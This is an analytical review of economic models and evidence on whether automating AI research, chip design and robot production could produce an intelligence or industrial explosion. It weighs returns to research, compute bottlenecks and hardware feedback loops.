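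- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simple loop.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

In the middle case, which Davidson and Houlden assume, estimates of labour's weight differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, that share is also labour's weight, and an r of 1.4 counts as only about 0.5, which implies that the loop fades. But Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, thought they would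 progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Taken literally, this gives labour a weight of nearly 0.8, so the same r counts as 1.1, which implies that the loop accelerates.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during that time. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. If σ is 2, for example, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to 2% more compute per employee.

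The data are rough. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but could distort them if it changed.

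Whitfill and Wu tried two specifications. In the baseline, the inputs to research are labour and raw compute, and the estimated σ is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The alternative replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute the company uses to train its models, and the estimate is then −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more of these experiments.

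The answers differ because the price of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. As compute got cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which is what they would do if it could replace labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that labour couldn't easily replace them.

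The baseline specification uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The alternative has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments is constant by assumption. The same training compute figures also appear on both sides of the equation, so part of its very close fit is automatic. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

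The specifications still give contrasting results in most of the checks, including one limited to DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But calculating compute prices differently lowers the baseline σ to 0.89, which is slightly on the side of complements but too close to 1 to rule out either complements or substitutes. The data therefore don't show whether a software explosion would run out of experiments.

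### Davidson's replies

Davidson answered a general form of the objection a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch had cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing and argued that, at a value like this, a software explosion would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculated how much faster research could go with unlimited labour and today's chips, assuming labour and compute currently have equal weight.

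| σ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

The manufacturing estimate implies that research could go at most about six times as fast as today, and the full range of economists' estimates implies limits between 2 and 100 times. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. With unlimited labour, a company could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise all of its software and think of much better ideas, and factories have no equivalent for most of these. He therefore thinks that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He infers σ from a guess about the limit, so his argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that research could go only five times as fast, which he accepts is a reasonable position for a sceptic.

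He also has reasons to distrust estimates from other industries. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times. Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. AIs doing research might reorganise in days or weeks.

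More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments. If training a model of a given capability takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. This does not help if experiments have to keep pace with the frontier, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative specification, because the frontier advances just as fast. But small experiments can be informative about much larger models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

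Davidson's best reply draws on the past decade, when the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell significantly. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. A sceptic could still argue that growing compute sustained progress by making new kinds of algorithm worth using.

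An explosion would need only one way around the compute bottleneck. Prompting, fine-tuning and better scaffolding all take little compute, though Ord doubts that scaffolding alone can go far. If Davidson's range for σ is right, the shortage of compute would matter little until AI labour was about 100,000 times the human contribution. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year, a much more demanding threshold than an r above 1.

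### Algorithms that work only at large scale

Algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and others, *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, which estimates that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. For example, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. If companies had stopped adding compute, some of their algorithmic progress would have been worth much less.

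In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T, so better algorithms always help. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, in which capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In this model, a software explosion stops once A reaches T, even if r is well above 1.

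Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a reply. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute and had little reason to look for anything else. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for ways to get more out of the same compute, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent.

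How much this reply matters depends on how fast such a search would go. If progress on fixed compute took as much research effort as before but ran at the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, an r of 1.4 would fall to about 0.6. The small-scale rate may understate the possible progress, since most of the effort went into large models. But it's the only one of these figures that comes close to describing progress without growing compute, and it suggests the loop would fade.

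### The objection from data

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data. Beren Millidge, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argued in 2025 that most of it does. Companies filter the text they use for pretraining and spend heavily on data for the later stages, such as worked examples and practice tasks. Filtering is probably a one-time gain. If the remaining gains from better data depend on human experts, a company that automated its own research would still have to wait for people outside it to produce the data.

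Human data is also limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may struggle to write useful examples for AI systems that are better than they are.

The main reply is that models can produce their own training data where a computer can check the results. In mathematics and coding, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. AI could also help design the practice tasks. According to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data, which would reduce the problem. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Millidge's view, however.

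This reply works better for AI research than for most subjects, because an AI agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result. In biology, the equivalent feedback may come from slow and expensive laboratory work. If data is short, the software loop might therefore keep running, but with AI improving much faster at AI research than at subjects where nobody can check an answer quickly.

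### Experiments that could settle the dispute

AI companies increased labour and compute together, so better data on past spending wouldn't cleanly separate their effects. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare how much progress each team makes. If a team with ten times the labour and no extra compute does almost as well as a team with ten times as much of both, compute isn't a serious bottleneck.

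Such a trial would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people would cost less and be more relevant, since an explosion would rely on AI labour. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. The answers would be guesses by people who make these choices. Gundlach's result needs a separate test, which would measure the gains from new algorithms at several fixed amounts of training compute.

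In a July 2026 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The researchers interviewed people who had worked on the same problem and estimated that each 1% gain in speed had cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, even including compute. But their returns diminished much faster than people's did, and their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

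Cunningham and colleagues read this as evidence that spending more on AI labour currently adds little to this kind of research. The evidence is limited because the agents' results come from a single run on one small model, and newer agents may keep finding improvements for longer. The study also did not vary labour and compute separately, so it can't determine σ. It does bear on the effective size of the automated workforce, because if many copies of a model find the same easy improvements and then get stuck, 20 million of them would do the work of far fewer than 20 million human researchers.

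## How does a widening of what AI can do drive an explosion?

When many copies of an AI system find the same easy improvements and then get stuck, adding more copies helps little. Progress picks up again if the next system can do research that the last one couldn't. A capability-driven explosion depends mainly on such gains in ability, and models based only on the amount of AI labour omit them.

### Why a million weak researchers may not equal one strong one

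On some tasks, running many copies of a model makes up for weak ability. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and a computer can check the answers, a million copies will almost certainly solve it. More copies don't help if the model can never solve the problem, and they help little if nobody can tell which answers are good. Good research directions are often hard to identify in this way, since it can take months of experiments to find out whether a choice was right.

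Tadepalli cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which AI research is like picking apples, and AI can reach only up to a certain height. More pickers clear the lower branches sooner, but the higher apples stay on the tree until AI can reach them.

The simple software loop has no such height limit, so Ord says it describes a labour explosion. If software becomes a thousand times as efficient, the same chips run a thousand times as many researchers, each as able as before. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge the same gap in their model. Explosive growth in algorithm quality implies explosive growth in the number of AIs, but the AIs also get explosively smarter only if intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute grows.

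Counting labour is practical for modellers because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. The number of researchers has natural units, as does the share of research tasks that AI can do, which Tadepalli uses to measure capability.

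### A model with both kinds of progress

In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks. AI's capability is the share of these tasks it can do, and its efficiency is its output per unit of compute. A company has a fixed human staff, who can do any task, and a fixed stock of inference chips, which can do only the automated ones.

The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Writing code a hundred times faster helps little if people still need a week to decide what to test. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how well one research task can replace another, and its baseline value is 0.61.

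The company allocates people and compute to get as much research as possible. As long as AI puts more work into each of its tasks than people put into each of theirs, people leave the automated tasks entirely. Research output, as a multiple of what the staff could produce alone, is then:

output = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and X is the amount of AI labour as a multiple of the human staff. If AI labour is spread more thinly than this, some people return to the automated tasks, and output is simply 1 + X. With σ at 0.61, the equations give these outputs:

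| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | about 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | about 960 | about 134,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output only from 4.3 to 5.5 times its level before automation, and no amount of AI labour can raise it above 5.9 times. The same number of people still have to do the other half of the tasks. They can put twice as much labour into each one, which would double output even if all tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. The ceiling is higher than that because abundant work on the automated tasks partly compensates for scarce work on the rest.

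At 90%, the ceiling is about 370, but if a company has only ten times its staff in AI labour, its output can't exceed 11, the total of its ten units of AI labour and one of human labour. Raising capability from 90% to 99% therefore gains it almost nothing.

### Why neither kind of progress is enough alone

Tadepalli combines this with the usual law of motion. Each 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). With compute and staff fixed, an explosion requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

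- efficiency returns = λη / β
- capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the familiar r, applied to the compute needed to run AI. They measure how many times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns measure how many times the ceiling in the table's last column doubles for the same doubling of effort. The smaller of the two determines the long-run outcome, however high the other is.

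If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI labour becomes abundant but the human tasks shrink too slowly, so research moves only as fast as the people doing them. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and some therefore regard full automation as essential for explosive growth. In this model, however, the human share only has to shrink fast enough for the ceiling it puts on research to rise faster than ideas become harder to find.

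If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more tasks, but the same amount of AI labour is spread across all of them, so each gets less. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. Without large enough gains, the workforce can't keep up as ideas get harder to find, and growth slows just as it would with a fixed human team.

### If the company keeps buying compute

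Both conditions assume a fixed stock of chips, but AI companies buy more every year. New inference chips add AI labour just as better efficiency does, so a shortage of labour no longer holds back capability gains. If the stock grows at a steady rate and capability returns are above 1, the equations imply that progress settles into steady exponential growth even when efficiency returns are below 1. For every doubling of compute, efficiency would eventually double once if efficiency returns were 0.5, and four times if they were 0.8.

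This could be very fast, but it would slow down if the purchases stopped. It would accelerate only if the purchases sped up, for example because better AI brought in more money. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can happen within a single company, whose rising revenue pays for more chips and data long before AI has much effect on national output. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

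Extra inference chips do not ease the human bottleneck. When AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is 5.9 no matter how many chips the company owns. Extra training compute does ease the bottleneck, because larger training runs produce models that can do more tasks. Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy builds on this link by estimating how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. A company that buys chips for both training and inference eases both the human bottleneck and the compute constraint, so the fixed-compute conditions are stricter than those real companies face.

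### What the data imply

If past growth was roughly steady, each kind of returns equals a ratio of growth rates, so Tadepalli can estimate the returns without knowing λ, β, η and μ separately.

The main evidence on efficiency is the price of using models with published weights. After an adjustment for cheaper hardware, these prices imply that the compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 3.2-fold a year. Averaging this with three estimates based on training compute gives 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain by the logarithm of yearly staff growth gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

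Capability is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, in four steps:

1. A model can do every task that takes a skilled person less time than its horizon, and no longer ones.
2. Research work is spread across short and long tasks in the same way as METR's test tasks. Above four hours, the share of work-hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−1.31), so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.
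3. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
4. Better software accounts for 46% of that growth, and more training compute for the rest.

Together these imply that software progress alone shrinks the human share of research by about two-thirds a year. The capability returns come to 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold. A little more than twofold would be enough to drive an explosion.

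To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence so, as Tadepalli stresses, it isn't a probability of an explosion. Efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle, and this finding is more robust because efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. At the baseline values, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

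### How far to trust the calibration

The efficiency estimate depends heavily on which source is used. One of the four inputs comes from Gundlach's work on algorithms that help only at large scale, and counts only the gains that don't depend on scale. Those gains were about 9% a year, and using them alone would put efficiency returns at 0.1. Using only the evidence from prices would put them at about 1.4. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The estimate also depends on which staff figures are used. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise efficiency returns above 4.

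The capability estimate has more room for error before it falls below 1, but the evidence for it is weaker. The exponent of 1.31 comes from just 15 tasks, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Fitting the curve to all tasks over one hour gives 0.52 instead. σ has also not been estimated directly for research tasks, so Tadepalli uses 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the economy. If σ were zero, meaning no task could make up for another, the ceiling would rise much more slowly. Either change alone reduces capability returns to between 1.3 and 1.4, and both together reduce them to about 0.5.

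Another problem is that METR's tasks have a clear scope, automatic scoring and little outside context. The work that people keep longest may lack these features, in which case its length would be a poor guide to when AI can do it. The human share could then shrink quickly at first and much more slowly later, but the model assumes a constant rate.

The model covers whether AI labour can replace human labour but leaves out experiments, so a shortage of compute for experiments could stop an explosion even if both conditions held.

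### Better judgement instead of more workers

Tadepalli's model counts capability only up to the human level, so if AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, this would count as greater efficiency on a task already automated. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group behind *AI 2027*, makes such gains the main driver of an explosion. It focuses on research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

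Once AI can do all the coding, faster coding helps less and less, because the company lacks the compute to run the experiments it already has code for. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, even with no further gains in coding and no more compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this a "taste-only singularity". In its simulations, some explosions go from full automation of AI research to superintelligence in only months, while others stall until more compute arrives.

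This is the most direct case for quality over quantity, and it answers the objection about experiments better than the case for a larger workforce does. But its authors say that some of the model's values are intuitive guesses, and how fast taste improves is especially hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compared AI with human researchers on research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. That is real progress, but the comparison comes from the model's developer, and it tested individual decisions rather than the ability to direct a research programme for months.

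Other evidence is mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, reviewers in one study rated AI-generated research ideas highly relative to human ones, but in another study AI showed weaknesses in both taste and execution when it tried to carry research through.

### Narrow capabilities could surge without broad ones

A loop that improves AI research only needs AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore let only narrow capabilities feed back into progress in their model. Broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy, may also accelerate, depending on how much of each algorithmic improvement carries over to them and whether that amount is falling.

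For example, suppose the loops through algorithms and narrow capabilities have a total strength of 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The corresponding total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Algorithms would then improve at an ever faster percentage rate, while the growth of broad capabilities would slow.

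The carry-over could weaken because the two kinds of capability need different things. An agent optimising a training algorithm gets a quick, reliable score. Much other work has no such score and may need data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is the more likely kind in the near term. They expect it to reach other fields where answers are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics, while messier fields lag behind.

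Such a split might end if a narrow system discovered a general method, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples or to keep learning while in use, because progress would then spread quickly. But agents that are good at raising benchmark scores may be poor at finding such methods, so the narrow loop might run out of improvements before it produced anything broader. Tadepalli's capability condition suggests the same danger, because AI research includes tasks that are hard to score. If AI can't learn those tasks, they would hold back the narrow loop too.

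### Sudden jumps without feedback

AI could also suddenly become much more capable without improving itself. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a series of posts that maps disagreements about AI risk, distinguishes such jumps from intelligence explosions. It defines a discontinuity as a very large and sudden gain compared with the previous trend. Yudkowsky expects both a discontinuity and an explosion, Christiano expects an explosion without a discontinuity, and Hanson expects neither.

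A jump in what AI can do could come from adding one missing component, since a system may do nothing without it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of emulating a human brain on a computer, where 99% of the work would probably yield far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. An ordinary breakthrough could also cause a jump if very few remain, since each would then account for a large share of the remaining progress. If dozens remain, the last would add only a little to systems that were already almost as useful.

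Suppose a company has AI labour worth 100 times its staff, but its AI can't do more than half the research tasks because it lacks one skill. If gaining that skill raised the share to 90%, Tadepalli's equations imply that research output would rise from 5.5 to 68 times the human level in a single step. Whether progress then kept accelerating would still depend on the two kinds of returns.

In a milder example from 2024, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these methods caused the change. If they did, a major new component made the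 trend steeper without producing a leap. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the index has risen fairly smoothly with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude, which is evidence against a sudden threshold. But an index that averages many benchmarks can hide an abrupt gain in one skill, and the lack of one skill may be all that holds up research.

The other possible cause is a hardware overhang, in which there are already enough chips to run many copies of a new system, or to run it very fast, when it arrives. Companies that train frontier models are partly in this position, since they can run many copies of a model on the chips they used to train it. How much this helps depends on what the copies can do. In the table above, ten times as much AI labour raises output by about a quarter if AI can do half the tasks, but about sixfold if it can do 90%.

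Companies can quickly put existing chips to new uses. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of AI's growing value in research. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and growth of that size can happen only once.

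## How would an explosion through chips and factories work?

A company that moves its existing chips onto AI research gets one large increase in research compute. Any further increase has to come from better chips or more chips, and AI could help make both. Davidson and colleagues describe a loop for each. In the chip technology loop, AI does the thinking work at chip designers such as Nvidia, at foundries such as TSMC, which manufacture other companies' designs, and at toolmakers such as ASML, whose machines print the circuits. Existing factories then make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots produce more chips by mining and transporting raw materials and by building and running chip factories (fabs).

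The extra compute trains better models and runs more copies of them, even if nobody improves the software. Those copies then design better chips or better robots. Because compute grows, a shortage of compute for experiments matters less than in a software explosion, but every cycle includes slow physical work.

AI would probably take over chip research and production later than software research. Chip researchers pass much of their specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, and they don't work at AI companies, so there is little data for training AI to replace them. Their tasks are also more varied than those of software researchers, and they have to run physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed more slowly than most of AI.

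### How long one trip round the loop takes

A factory can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but the first batch adds little to existing compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about 12 months to print as many chips as the world already has. They base this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled about once a year. A company could benefit sooner by reserving more of the new chips for its largest training runs.

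Other improvements take longer. If ASML develops a better lithography machine, it has to build copies and install them in fabs before anyone can print chips with them. A new fab takes years to build, and discoveries in materials science sometimes take a very long time to affect chips.

Design is the part of chipmaking that AI can shorten most easily, and OpenAI's first chip is an example. In June, OpenAI (2026) and the chipmaker Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models. OpenAI says it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who tested the chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring.

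According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI explored possible implementations of the Jalapeño chip, shortened the cycle of measuring and checking, and optimised the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fitted on the chip. AI also wrote some of the low-level code for running models on it, and for selected parts of one model this code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, it is unclear whether OpenAI and Broadcom used AI extensively, since they said only that it sped up parts of the process.

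Shan and colleagues put tape-out in late 2025. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026 and greater capacity in 2027. So about a year separates the finished design from its planned first use, and AI that could design a chip overnight would not have removed that year. AI can help with some of that year's work, such as testing and programming, but it can't help as easily with manufacturing.

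Jalapeño, the result of this pass through the loop, does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with, which is less than a doubling. It isn't designed for training, so it can be used to run more AI researchers but not to train better ones directly.

Newer companies want AI to do nearly all of the design. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports the account of one, Architect Labs, in *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* ("The world's first chip designed entirely by AI!"). Two human architects wrote a specification for Redwood, a small AI chip for robots and drones, and the company's AI system designed and verified it in under two weeks. AI models running on Redwood then found ways to improve it. But the design has so far run only on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire to imitate another. No factory has made Redwood, so the claim that it would do 3.4 times as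 much work per watt as a comparable Nvidia product is a projection.

Established suppliers are also using AI to automate chip design. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents from Synopsys, a maker of chip design software. The company expects to make them generally available by the end of 2026. Some of this help will only keep the industry at its present pace. According to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the engineering work needed for a new chip doubles roughly every three years.

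Davidson and colleagues don't think the slowest steps would set the pace of the whole loop, because AI would take over the quick steps first and the resulting progress would help shorten the slow ones. They also expect slow fields such as basic materials science to contribute only a small part of the gains. This second argument applies less well to lithography, because they count ASML's research among the main sources of progress, and its results take much longer to reach the factory than a new chip design does.

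### The evidence on returns

The delays determine how soon progress can speed up, but whether it speeds up at all depends again on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. The historical record is much more favourable for chips than for software. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing performance per dollar, or roughly a 32-fold improvement.

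Figures in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* give nearly the same answer. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold and the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. That is just over four doublings of input and about 20 of output. (The article itself speaks of a fivefold gain per doubling of investment, which its own numbers contradict.)

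AI would double only some of these inputs, so Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, adjust the figure in several steps:

1. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers r from 5 to 3.
2. Better chips run more AI researchers and also train more capable ones, which roughly doubles r to 6.
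3. Researchers have already made the easiest improvements, which lowers r to about 4.
4. Experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, which lowers r by some further amount.

They conclude that r is still "comfortably above 1". The 60% step is the most questionable. It assumes that extra thinking can keep making up for a fixed amount of laboratory equipment. Critics of a software explosion reject the same assumption about experiment compute. If chip research needs test chips and prototype machines in proportion to the number of ideas tested, the historical r is a poor guide to what thinking alone could achieve.

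In chip production, twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many robots and factories, so r is 1 even without better technology. If the larger robot population also leads to any improvement in robots, r rises above 1 and growth accelerates. Scarcer raw materials lower r, though Davidson and colleagues say that innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill compare the process to human history, in which more people produced more food and more ideas about farming. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. They argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software because this reasoning doesn't depend on a disputed estimate of research productivity.

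Davidson and colleagues turn all this into rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI had taken over the work:

| What AI has taken over | Alone | With the earlier loops |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

These odds are the researchers' judgements, which they call "very rough". They leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow the process, so the overall odds are lower.

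The combined odds are higher because the loops' r values add, but the loops would also tend to fail together. Both hardware loops would weaken if more compute stopped making AI more intelligent, and all three loops would weaken if more intelligence stopped helping research. Davidson and colleagues seem to allow for this, since they put the odds for the software and chip technology loops combined at 75%. If those two loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be about 83%.

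Even with a high chance of acceleration, the explosion could start slowly. Under the simple formula for the software loop, an r of 4 would make each doubling take about 0.6 times as long as the last. A chip loop could follow that pattern only if factories delivered each improvement sooner, or if each new generation of chips brought a larger gain than the one before. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, an explosion through all three loops begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.

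### Robots that build robots

Robots that could build and run chip factories could probably build most other things too, including more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is named for a rapid expansion in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. This expansion would feed back into AI by supplying more energy and chips. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, partly because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, whereas building a million copies of the first good general-purpose robot would take years.

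AI could raise physical output before robots can replace human labour. It could watch manual workers through phone cameras and advise them in real time, reorganise their companies, and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, and that office workers moving to manual jobs might double the workforce. Together, these changes would raise output roughly tenfold, but only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Further growth would need robots that replace human labour, and eventually perhaps machines that build things atom by atom.

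The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Three estimates suggest how fast industry could double if AI could control machines as well as people control their bodies:

- Davidson and Hadshar start from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If factories made only more factories, they would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year.
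- MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give an example in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them do so. The stock then doubles about every two and a half years.
- Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. Fully automated, they could double their output about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

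Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot working day and night might do $240,000 worth of manual work a year, and so pay for itself in five months. They trust this method less, because at that speed companies would have to build new factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Allowing for the extra cost of building that fast brings the estimate back to about a year.

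The estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent evidence that an industrial explosion would happen, because each assumes that machines can do all the necessary work and that their owners put most of the output into building more machines. In Binder's model, industry that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months.

The first doubling would also be slower. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. Davidson and Hadshar conclude in their appendix that the initial doubling time for robots would be "a few years", longer than the one year in their main text.

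Converting existing factories could shorten this stage. According to 80,000 Hours, the world's car factories make about 90 million cars a year and might make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots instead. American car factories made a similar switch to military aircraft during the Second World War.

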